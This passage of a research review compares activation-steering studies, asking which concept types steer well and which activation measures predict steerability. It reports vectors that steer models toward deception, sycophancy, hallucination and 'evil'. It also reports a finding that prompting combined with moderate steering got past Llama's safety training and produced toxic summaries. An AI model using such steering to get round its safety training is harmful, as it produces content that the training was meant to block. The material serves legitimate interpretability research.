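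Steering had the largest effect when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal effect when it favoured the wrong one. It slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers but didn't reliably correct mistakes. It lowered the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the right one.

As with function vectors, a vector that is the same for every question can only select from what the model has already learned. If a company appointed a new director yesterday, steering the model toward truthfulness won't make it produce the director's name. The same limit applies to steering a model to speak as a public figure it knows little about.

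REMEDI can supply the missing name because it starts from a written sentence that contains it, such as "The company's director is Maria Lopez". The model turns the sentence into activations, and REMEDI adds a transformed version of these to the activation for the company. In the occupation experiment, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5% to 66% when the prompt contained only a person's first name. But the information comes from the written text, so each new fact needs its own sentence. Putting that sentence in the prompt is usually simpler, and current models are much better than GPT-J at using it.

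## Which types come out ahead when they are tested side by side?

To rank the types of concept, researchers have to test several of them under the same protocol, because scores from studies that use different models, vectors and tests aren't comparable. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, but none covers all seven types in the survey by Wehner and colleagues.

### Fifty behaviours at one layer

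In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits (the Big Five), misalignment behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, persona archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style and format cues such as double spacing.

They built the vectors in much the same way as persona vectors, recording activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and adding the vectors at the same layer. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100, using a separate rubric for each behaviour. For the prompting baseline, they simply told the model who it was ("You are...") and asked the question. These are the average scores for the intended trait:

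| Category | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format varied widely. Double spacing responded well to steering, while capital letters often scored below prompting.

Steering made the text much less relevant and coherent. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all the behaviours together, so the drop for each category is unknown. If the personality answers had average relevance and coherence, the harmonic mean of trait expression, relevance and coherence would be about 56 for steering and 85 for prompting. Steering's small lead on personality is therefore only in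 trait expression.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift dispositions, which affect how a model speaks, but can't supply the knowledge an identity requires. If they are right, a Marie Curie vector changes the style of an answer but doesn't make the model use what it knows about her life.

### Doubts about the category averages

The comparison does not include the unsteered model, which matters more for some categories than for others. An ordinary chat model rarely talks like Marie Curie, so nearly all of the 51.4 points for public figures must come from steering. But it may already score high on traits such as dependability, as Feng and colleagues found. If the personality traits averaged 70 without steering, steering added about 21 points to personality and about 51 to public figures, so ranking the two by improvement would reverse their order.

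Bas and Novak's coefficient sweep is also hard to reconcile with the averages. When they varied the coefficient from 1 to 20, archetypes and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. In the comparison with prompting, however, steering averaged 90.8 for personality and only 67.1 for archetypes. If archetypes can peak above 90.8, steering should be able to beat their prompting score of 88.7. The comparison may have used a coefficient that suited personality better, or the sweep may have understated personality's scores because it also varied the number of examples used to make each vector. Public figures did worst in both experiments.

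The misalignment result depends heavily on hallucination, where steering gained more than 60 points over prompting. Steering leads by an average of 1.9 points across the category's ten behaviours. If the hallucination gain uses the same baseline as that average, steering would trail by about 4.6 points without hallucination. A high score is also least convincing for hallucination, because Raj found that it rose whichever way he steered.

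Using layer 15 for everything may have put some categories at a disadvantage, since the best layer varies from concept to concept. For example, Stolfo and colleagues searched for a suitable layer for the instruction to write in capital letters and found one in all four of their models. The poor result at layer 15 is therefore weak evidence about whether capital letters can be steered in general.

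The categories also give the judge different kinds of evidence. An answer about breakfast can easily sound extraverted, but it has few chances to sound specifically like Alan Turing. Bas and Novak acknowledge that the judge may prefer caricatures to subtle portrayals. They also list as limitations that they steered only one model and at only one layer.

### Can a vector bring out biographical facts?

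The claim about knowledge is easier to test directly. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) steered the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, between two people named Newton, the physicist Isaac and the American football player Cam. They trained a nonlinear predictor, a recursive feature machine, on the activations at each layer and used the direction to which its predictions were most sensitive as that layer's steering vector. They added these vectors at nearly every layer.

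When asked what Newton was known for, the unsteered model described Isaac Newton. With the Cam Newton vectors added, it correctly answered that Newton played quarterback for the Carolina Panthers, was the first pick in the 2011 draft and lost Super Bowl 50 to the Denver Broncos. Steering in the other direction made the model credit Cam Newton with the *Principia Mathematica*, although it gave his birth year as 1646 instead of Isaac Newton's 1643.

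Other vectors for the same two people worked much worse. With vectors from principal components, the model's output described Newton as having won championships with the Los Angeles Lakers, a basketball team. With vectors from linear regression, the output still included Isaac's laws of motion but added that Newton had invented the first baseball. These vectors had moved the model towards sport in general, not towards the right person. A poor vector for Marie Curie could fail in the same way, by moving the model towards scientists in general.

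These are a few published examples, and Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the coefficient and the choice of layers. The name "Newton" in the question also narrowed the possibilities, whereas a model steered towards Marie Curie gets no such hint. Still, the examples show that steering can make a model retrieve facts it has already learned about a person, just as a function vector can make it retrieve capital cities. Bas and Novak's claim therefore seems too strong, unless it covers only facts that the model never learned.

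Beaglehole and colleagues also got the model to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, which takes a lot of precise knowledge. They ran 15 of the translations that a judge had given the top score. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the last worked after they removed an extra bracket. Success again depended on the method, and vectors from principal components produced no valid programs. In contrast, all five methods they tried could switch the model between human languages, with similar scores. A study that used only principal components would therefore have found a much larger difference between the two types of concept than one that used the nonlinear predictor.

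### A ranking that changes with one token

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) provides the best evidence that the steering method affects how the types rank. It covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of bacteria, for example), love of a particular place, moods, expertise in a field, and personas such as Albert Einstein and Elon Musk.

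For each concept, Davarmanesh and colleagues gave Llama 400 statements to comment on and told it to personify the concept for half of them. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of Llama's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Earlier work recorded the activation at the same one of these tokens in every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, for each layer, the token whose attention to the instruction was highest.

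To test a vector, they asked the steered model five questions suited to the class and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer showed the concept. They tried several coefficients and counted a question as a success if any of them worked. The first three columns of results use difference-in-means vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, and the last uses their full method:

| Class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen by attention | Full method |
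|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.5% | 5.9% | 75.6% | 91.5% |
| Love of a place | 72.3% | 15.4% | 77.3% | 95.6% |
| Moods | 53.9% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Personas | 39.0% | 48.9% | 60.2% | 93.6% |
| Expertise | 9.2% | 43.1% | 61.0% | 96.5% |

Fears are the easiest class to steer in the first column and by far the hardest in the second, although both columns use the same model, concepts and questions. A researcher who recorded only the closing marker would have concluded that fears can hardly be steered.

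The full method nearly removes the differences between the classes. It trains the nonlinear predictor of Beaglehole and colleagues on different labels, which weight each prompt containing the instruction by how strongly the chosen token attended to the instruction, rather than treating all such prompts as equally good examples. The new labels matter a lot, since the same predictor scored only 62.7% on personas with ordinary labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried more coefficients with the new labels, but using the same range with the old labels raised the persona score only to 67%.

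The test is lenient, though, which may hide remaining differences. It favours steering by keeping the best result from up to ten coefficients, it doesn't score coherence separately, and its published examples ask for at most 20 words. One answer passes for Einstein because it calls the listener "mein young friend" and mentions a magic lantern. An answer like this needs no biographical facts, so the 93.6% for personas doesn't show that the model used any.

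The detailed results support part of Bas and Novak's ranking. Moods scored higher than personas in all 30 combinations of method and token that Davarmanesh and colleagues tried with ordinary labels on the 8B model, and in seven of eight comparisons on two 70B Llama models. But a difference in knowledge can't easily explain this, because fears are also dispositions, and they scored lower than personas in all eight comparisons on the larger models. An answer that expresses a fear of bacteria has to bring in bacteria, while a cheerful mood can show in almost any sentence. How specific the target is may therefore matter more than whether it is a disposition or an identity.

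### Broad targets and exact ones

Fan and colleagues ran one of two studies that deliberately varied specificity. They divided 150 concepts into three levels of 50. The low level covers surface features such as emojis, bold text and capitals, the middle level covers actions such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, and the high level covers personas and topics. Averaged over three small models and two ways of building vectors, 10.6% of steered outputs succeeded at the low level, 23.6% at the middle level and 21.8% at the high level. The low level had the lowest success rate in all six combinations of model and method, usually about half that of the others. The middle level scored slightly higher than the high level in all six.

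These percentages are averages over every coefficient tried (45 for difference-in-means), so a concept that could be steered perfectly at five coefficients and not at all at the rest would score only 11%. Emojis may be such a case, with only a narrow range of coefficients between those that produce no emojis and those that produce nothing but emojis.

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the best coefficient for each concept on separate validation questions. They also vary type and specificity independently, with eight concepts for each combination. The table shows their results averaged over three 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each score is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and ranges from 0 to 4. Steering uses the difference-in-means method, and prompting uses a written instruction without examples.

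| Type | Steering, broad | Steering, middle | Steering, exact | Prompting, broad | Prompting, middle | Prompting, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | 2.86 | 2.77 | 0.29 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Personality | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Sentiment | 2.69 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 3.15 | 3.17 | 2.79 |

When the target is broad, the three types' scores under steering differ by at most 0.17 points. In every type, scores are more than 2.5 points lower for exact targets than for broad ones. Within sentiment, for example, it is easy to steer a model to be more enthusiastic but nearly impossible to steer it to use the word "hooray".

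The collapse is partly due to difference-in-means. Vectors trained with RePS, the output-optimisation method that did well on topics, scored much higher on exact targets, between 1.2 and 1.5 in all three types. That is still only about half the prompting score for language features and about 40% of it for personality and sentiment.

Exact targets also leave less room for partial success. Many sentences can express autonomy, but an answer must contain "self-authored" to hit that exact target. Prompted models still pass this test easily, so its strictness can't explain the gap between steering and prompting.

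### Four properties of a summary

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared types of concepts on the practical task of summarising news articles, conversations and scientific papers. They steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the difference in mean activations between the two sides of 100 text pairs. They scored most properties with classifiers and checked separately how well the summaries matched human-written ones.

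Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability in every model size and dataset tested. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering coefficient exceeded about 2, by which point the model often just repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

The four scales can't be compared directly, but steering on each can be compared with the effect of a written instruction. In the smallest Llama model, an instruction to be positive raised sentiment by 0.35, while steering raised it by 0.28 at a coefficient of 1 and by 0.87 at 2. For topic, steering matched the instruction at 1 and had about five times its effect at 2. For simpler language, steering matched the instruction at 1 but had less effect at 2, and it was worse than the instruction at making language more complex. Relative to prompting, the three types were similar under mild steering, but strong steering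 worked better for sentiment and topic than for simpler language. In larger models, steering and prompting were about equally effective.

Steering sentiment also made the model invent facts more often than steering readability did. This seems natural, because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its claims, but it has to leave things out or make things up to write a cheerful summary of a disaster.

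The result for toxicity conflicts with Bas and Novak's view that misaligned conduct is among the easiest to steer. Safety training discourages both toxicity and power-seeking, yet only toxicity resisted steering. Prompting alone also failed to produce toxicity, but combining it with moderate steering made Llama 3B write coherent toxic summaries. The model was therefore able to write them, but its training kept either method from working alone.

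### Does steering beat prompting on personality?

Bas and Novak's most favourable result for steering is that it beat prompting on personality. But *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompts with a few examples beat difference-in-means vectors on a personality questionnaire and on open-ended answers. It also found little room to raise openness, because models already score near the top. This is another reason to want unsteered scores to compare with Bas and Novak's 90.8.

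Differences in prompt quality probably explain the disagreement. For broad personality targets, Xu and colleagues' steering vectors scored slightly higher than a written instruction in all three models. When they added three examples to the prompt, prompting tied with steering in Gemma and scored clearly higher in the other two (3.15 to 2.78 in Qwen and 3.25 to 2.58 in Llama). Bas and Novak used a one-line prompt, so their result shows only that steering can match a simple request for a personality trait, not that it can match the best available prompt.

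### Which differences have other studies repeated?

The most reliable difference is that broad targets are easier to steer than exact surface details. Fan et al. and Xu et al. found this independently, in six models altogether, using different concepts and scoring rules. The difference appears within several types, including personality, sentiment and language. Some surface features, such as the output language, are exceptions and are easy to steer.

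The evidence that general dispositions are easier to steer than particular people is weaker. Davarmanesh and colleagues' results for moods and personas agree with Bas and Novak's, but the gap ranged from about 3 to 70 percentage points depending on the method, so much of it may be due to poor vectors. Neither study shows that missing knowledge causes the gap, and the Newton examples are evidence against that explanation.

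Other differences between types have not held up. Steering personality works better than prompting for it only when the prompt is basic, and misaligned conduct ranges from easy to very hard to steer, depending on the behaviour. In the one study that matched personality, sentiment and broad language features for specificity, all three could be steered nearly equally well.

None of these studies compares grammar, values or factual beliefs with personality or style. Brumley and colleagues compared exact tasks with changes of tone, and the exact tasks looked easier to steer with function vectors but harder with in-context vectors. AxBench is much better for comparing methods than types, because most of its concepts were topics or particular words.

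## What makes one concept easier to steer than another?

A concept's type only weakly predicts how well steering will work, so researchers have looked for a better predictor in the activations, ideally one they can calculate before steering. They have proposed four: whether the contrastive pairs give similar directions, how cleanly activations with and without the concept separate, whether the direction stays the same across questions, and whether it favours the right words in the model's vocabulary.

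### Do the contrastive pairs agree?

A difference-in-means vector is an average, and an average can hide disagreement. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and let v be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measures directional agreement as

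agreement = average over i of (Δᵢ · v) / (|Δᵢ| |v|)

where |v| is the length of v. This is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. It is 1 if every difference points the same way and close to 0 if most of them are nearly perpendicular to the vector. For example, the differences (3,1) and (3,−1) average to (3,0), and their agreement is 0.95. The differences (1,3) and (1,−3) are just as long, but they mostly cancel out. Their average is (1,0) and their agreement is 0.32.

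Braun tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues used. He built each vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. Datasets with higher agreement had higher steerability, larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and all three relationships were statistically significant.

He also found that uneven lengths among the differences do not explain the failures. If the lengths varied widely, no single coefficient would suit every input, but their relative spread was about the same for all datasets. The datasets varied instead in how much their differences cancelled out. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length, agreement is 1 divided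 by this ratio, which makes it only moderate, at about 0.5, even for the most steerable datasets, and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

Part of the link between agreement and steerability is probably built in, because cancellation makes the vector shorter and steerability depends on the vector's length. In the example, one vector is three times as long as the other. The result for anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because shortening a vector weakens its effect but doesn't usually reverse it.

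Braun then tried to improve the vectors by testing seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or a filled-in answer. Instructions and examples made the differences much more consistent with each other. With two of the prompt types, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full set. Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the type.

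Agreement can thus help predict which behaviours will respond to steering, but raising it with better prompts did not make the behaviours easier to steer. This may be because an instruction repeated in every pair adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the answer. The behaviour seems to matter more than the prompts. Vectors from different prompt types sometimes had little in common, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but a dataset that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others.

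### How cleanly do the activations separate?

Instead of comparing pairs, one can treat the activations as two clouds of points and ask how far apart the clouds are relative to their size. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here V⁺ is the variance of the activations with the concept, added up over all dimensions, and V⁻ is the same for those without it. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the vector is (3,−1) and its squared length is 10. Each group of activations has a total variance of 1, so the ratio is 10/2 = 5. If each group had a total variance of 10, the same vector would give a ratio of only 0.5.

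They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They built vectors from half of each dataset by contrastive activation addition and measured steerability on the other half, at different layers of six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82, so Braun's finding holds for newer models too.

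Each data point is a dataset at a particular layer, so the overall correlation reflects differences between layers as well as between concepts. When Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between layers, the correlation was 0.74, so the ratio helps predict which concepts are easier to steer even after accounting for the layer. The correlation was also 0.74 when they removed the average differences between datasets, so the ratio can help to choose a layer for a given concept too.

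Bhattarai and Alhanai investigated what the ratio detects by simulating activations that contained one known concept direction and a random selection of others. The ratio was strongly correlated with how well difference-in-means recovered the known direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was only weakly related to the number of other directions (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped (−0.01). A high ratio may therefore mean that the vector has captured the concept and little else. But the simulation assumes that the concept has a single direction, which may not be true of real behaviours. They also stress that they found a correlation and did not test whether better separation causes better steering. As with agreement, part of the correlation may come from longer vectors, which raise both the ratio and steerability.

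Separation between activations is much more informative along the steering vector than along a direction chosen by a classifier. Braun found that activations for behaviours that were hard to steer overlapped along the steering vector, although a classifier could separate them along another direction. But he had 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will almost always separate two groups, even if the activations are assigned to them at random.

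### Does the direction hold from one question to the next?

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector often exists even for concepts that seem unsteerable, and that researchers miss it because they test the wrong layer or coefficient. They treat steering as a search problem. Their framework, GRACE (Granularity- and Representation-Aware Concept Engineering), uses the activations to decide where to search and to predict how hard the search will be.

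They tested 20 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of contrasting prompts, and they combined each pair with 100 questions, giving 500 activation differences per layer. They then searched for the best layer and coefficient by trying 50 combinations with a program that concentrates on promising ones, and ran each search three times. A judge rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the score was the average of the two.

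Some concepts scored well over a wide range of settings, while others worked only in a narrow range. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge worked best at layers 24 and 25. A restricted search that had to place the vector in layer 13 or 20 scored about 9 points lower.

The published results for Gemma 3 27B support the wider claim. After the search, the best steering scores averaged 87.2 over the 20 concepts, compared with 86.0 for the five written prompts and 89.3 for the best prompt for each concept. In AxBench, which tested vectors at fixed layers, difference-in-means scored far below prompting. A better search probably explains only part of the improvement, because AxBench also scored answers more strictly. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept gets 0 in AxBench but 50 under the plain average used here.

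Robertson and colleagues choose layers using A, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences at the end of the prompt. A is similar to Braun's directional agreement. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest A, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best score, and the best score hardly changed.

Concepts with a similar A could still differ greatly in how well they steered. Robertson and colleagues therefore look at where the disagreement comes from, using a measure they call granularity:

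G = γ / A

Here γ is the average similarity between differences that come from the same question but different prompt pairs. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, granularity is 1.2. Different prompt pairs then give fairly similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes between questions. Humour, for example, was context-dependent in all three models. A joke about taxes and a joke about gardening may need different changes to the activations, so a single vector has to be a compromise between them.

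Concepts with higher granularity tended to steer less well. Over the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity had a correlation of about −0.46 with the best score and 0.44 with the number of trials needed. The relationship with the best score also held within each of the three models, where the published tables give rank correlations of −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51. But it is moderate, since granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

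These are eight of the 20 concepts in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Concept | Type | Granularity | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | Trait | 0.96 | 93.5 |
| Cooking | Topic | 0.96 | 78.1 |
| Making up facts | Trait | 1.00 | 84.6 |
| Cryptography | Topic | 1.01 | 83.5 |
| Humour | Trait | 1.12 | 77.5 |
| Evil | Trait | 1.19 | 59.9 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Topic | 1.20 | 66.1 |
| Darkness | Topic | 1.23 | 81.7 |

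Topics and traits can each have high or low granularity. Robertson and colleagues describe high-granularity concepts as specific and low-granularity ones as abstract, but there are clear exceptions, such as cryptography, a specific topic with low granularity, and evil, an abstract trait with high granularity.

Some of the scores also reflect things other than steerability. The best setting for a professional tone was at layer 5 with a small coefficient, probably because a chat model already sounds professional, so steering had little to add. The judge also seems to rate some traits as incoherent even without steering. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic, coherence averaged only 45.5, so even a perfect vector for apathy would have scored badly.

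Low granularity is also harder to interpret than high granularity. In Gemma 3 27B, ten of the 20 concepts had values below 1, which means that differences from different prompts for the same question agreed less than differences did overall. This can happen because A, unlike γ, includes pairs that share a prompt. A low value may therefore reflect a strong effect of prompt wording, as well as a concept that is stable across questions.

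### Does the vector favour the right words?

Even a consistent, well-separated direction may have no effect if later layers don't turn it into the wanted output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa measures this with the logit lens. Normally, only the last layer's activation goes through the output matrix, which turns it into a score for each word. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's activation through the same matrix to show which word the model would choose if it stopped there.

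For a set of questions with one-word answers, the accuracy of the logit lens at layer k is

A_lin(k) = share of questions for which the right word has the highest score at layer k

If the model is completing "Paris is the capital of" and the lens gives "France" at layer 22, that question counts as correct for that layer. Billa also trains a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before it goes through the output matrix, and calls the resulting accuracy A_mlp. The Linear Accessibility Profile of a concept consists of A_lin, the gap between A_mlp and A_lin, and a measure of how much the output changes in response to small random changes at that layer.

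We can tell apart the three situations described at the start from A_mlp and A_lin. If A_mlp is low, the concept is absent. If only A_mlp is high, the concept is present, but in a form that difference-in-means can't use. If A_lin is high, difference-in-means can use it. In Gemma 2 2B, all five of Billa's main question sets were in the second situation at layer 15, with A_mlp above 0.7 and A_lin at 0, and steering there had no effect.

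The middle situation is the least certain of the three. For sequences such as days of the week, A_mlp was already above 0.5 at layer 1, so the trained network may be computing the next day itself rather than reading an answer the model has already computed. Billa did not test whether SAE features succeed in this situation.

The comparison between concepts used 24 sets of questions, each with two possible answers, about 22 examples per answer, and consistent wording. In five models, the highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target word's probability. For questions about continents, A_lin peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about whether a number is odd or even, A_lin typically stayed below 0.05, and steering changed the probability by less than 0.01.

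Whether steering works can depend on the layer. Billa used prompts whose answer is London and tried to steer the model's answer to Paris. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, in the middle of the model, the same method had no effect. In a small OLMo model, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8. In both models, A_lin was 0 at the layer where steering failed.

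This experiment also adds to the evidence that being able to separate a concept in the activations isn't enough to steer it. A trained probe could separate the target answers from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in early layers had no effect.

The high correlations partly reflect concepts with an A_lin near 0, which had almost no steering effect. Among sets with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two smaller models, but 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. One parity set had an A_lin of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003, because the vector ranked "odd" 13,440th in the vocabulary. For a gender set with an A_lin of 0.50, the increase was only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that would still have left plenty of room for an increase.

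A more serious limit is that the method needs a single right word, and no one word stands for honesty or an anxious manner. When Billa compared question sets that differed in their wording and number of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). Concept types differ in these same ways, so we can't yet use A_lin to predict whether honesty should be easier to steer than French.

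Some successful vectors, such as those for backtracking and antonyms, don't fit this explanation either, because they do more than directly favour certain words. They must work through later layers, which the logit lens skips. A_lin seems to predict whether a vector can make the model output a particular word, and a vector that turns London into Paris may do only that.

### Why did one study find no link?

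Bas and Novak report that separation doesn't predict steering success. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between the two was −0.045 (p = 0.756), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.24. That range is consistent with a weak relationship, but not with a correlation as strong as 0.76.

The five studies measured different things, however:

| Study | Predictor | Success | Correlation |
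|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Agreement between pairs, or separation along the vector | Change in answer scores, share of anti-steerable inputs | Significant |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared distance between the means, divided by variance | Change in answer scores per unit of coefficient | 0.76 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Granularity | Best average of concept and coherence in free text | −0.46 |
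| Billa | Accuracy of the logit lens | Increase in the probability of one word | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Bas and Novak | Difference between positive and negative examples | Average trait score in free text | −0.045 |

Bas and Novak describe separation once as a difference between activations and once as a difference in how strongly the positive and negative examples expressed the trait, so it isn't clear which they mean. If they mean the second, their result concerns the quality of the examples and doesn't conflict with the other studies.

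The regression hints at what separation measures, but doesn't settle it. A slope of −0.055 and a correlation of −0.045 together imply that separation varied about 0.8 times as much as the steering scores, which run from 0 to 100. That would be natural if separation were also a difference between the judge's scores, but something of a coincidence if it were a distance between activations.

If they did measure activations, they left out the variance. Two concepts can have equally distant means while one has compact clouds and the other has clouds that overlap almost completely. Raw distance also contains noise. If δ is the true difference, V the variance of the individual differences and n the number of pairs, the squared length of their average is expected to be

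|δ|² + V/n

With |δ|² = 10 and V = 100, this is 20 for ten pairs and 11 for a hundred. The vector from ten pairs is longer but less accurate. When Bas and Novak added more examples, the raw differences also shrank while steering improved. We should expect this if separation matters only relative to noise, though they took it as further evidence against separation as a predictor.

Bas and Novak also measured success differently. They used the trait score after steering, which partly reflects how strongly the model showed the trait beforehand. Steerability excludes that starting level because it measures only the change. Bas and Novak's use of a single layer can't be the whole explanation, because Braun also used one and still found a link.

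The test format may explain more. Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, built and tested vectors on multiple-choice questions, and results on those don't always predict a vector's effect on free text. In Robertson and colleagues' free-text tests, the predictor was useful but much weaker than those for multiple choice. To resolve the conflict, someone would need to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours and compare it with the gain over the unsteered model. For now, Bas and Novak's result is a good reason not to rely on raw distance, but weak evidence against the other measures.

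### Does the type still matter?

Robertson and colleagues' tables allow a rough check. Their 20 concepts divide evenly into ten topics or kinds of content, such as cooking, the sea and numbers, and ten traits, such as hedging, sycophancy and evil. The average best scores are almost the same:

| Model | Topics and content | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 85.9 |
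| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3 | 77.8 |

The largest gap between the average scores for traits and topics is less than 3 points, while scores for individual traits in Llama alone range from 59.9 to 93.5. Knowing that a concept is a trait therefore barely helps predict its score. Granularity was slightly higher for topics in all three models, but topics did not score lower on average, perhaps because the judge's coherence rating lowered the scores of traits such as apathy.

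Bhattarai and Alhanai's results also suggest that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steerability across at least some types of concept. They found no sign that this relationship depended on whether a dataset concerned personas, truthfulness or safety. By contrast, another of their measures, the number of dimensions that the differences occupy, correlated positively with steerability for truthfulness and safety but negatively for personas.

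None of the five studies tests whether a concept's type still helps predict how easily it can be steered once these properties are known. Such a test would need concepts of every type, and would use both type and the activation measures to predict the same outcome. I expect type would matter less in that test but still matter, because the activation measures don't capture how strongly the model shows the concept before steering or whether it has the necessary ability, and both vary between types. For example, even if the contrastive pairs for spelling words backwards agreed perfectly and separated cleanly, a model that can't spell backwards would still fail.
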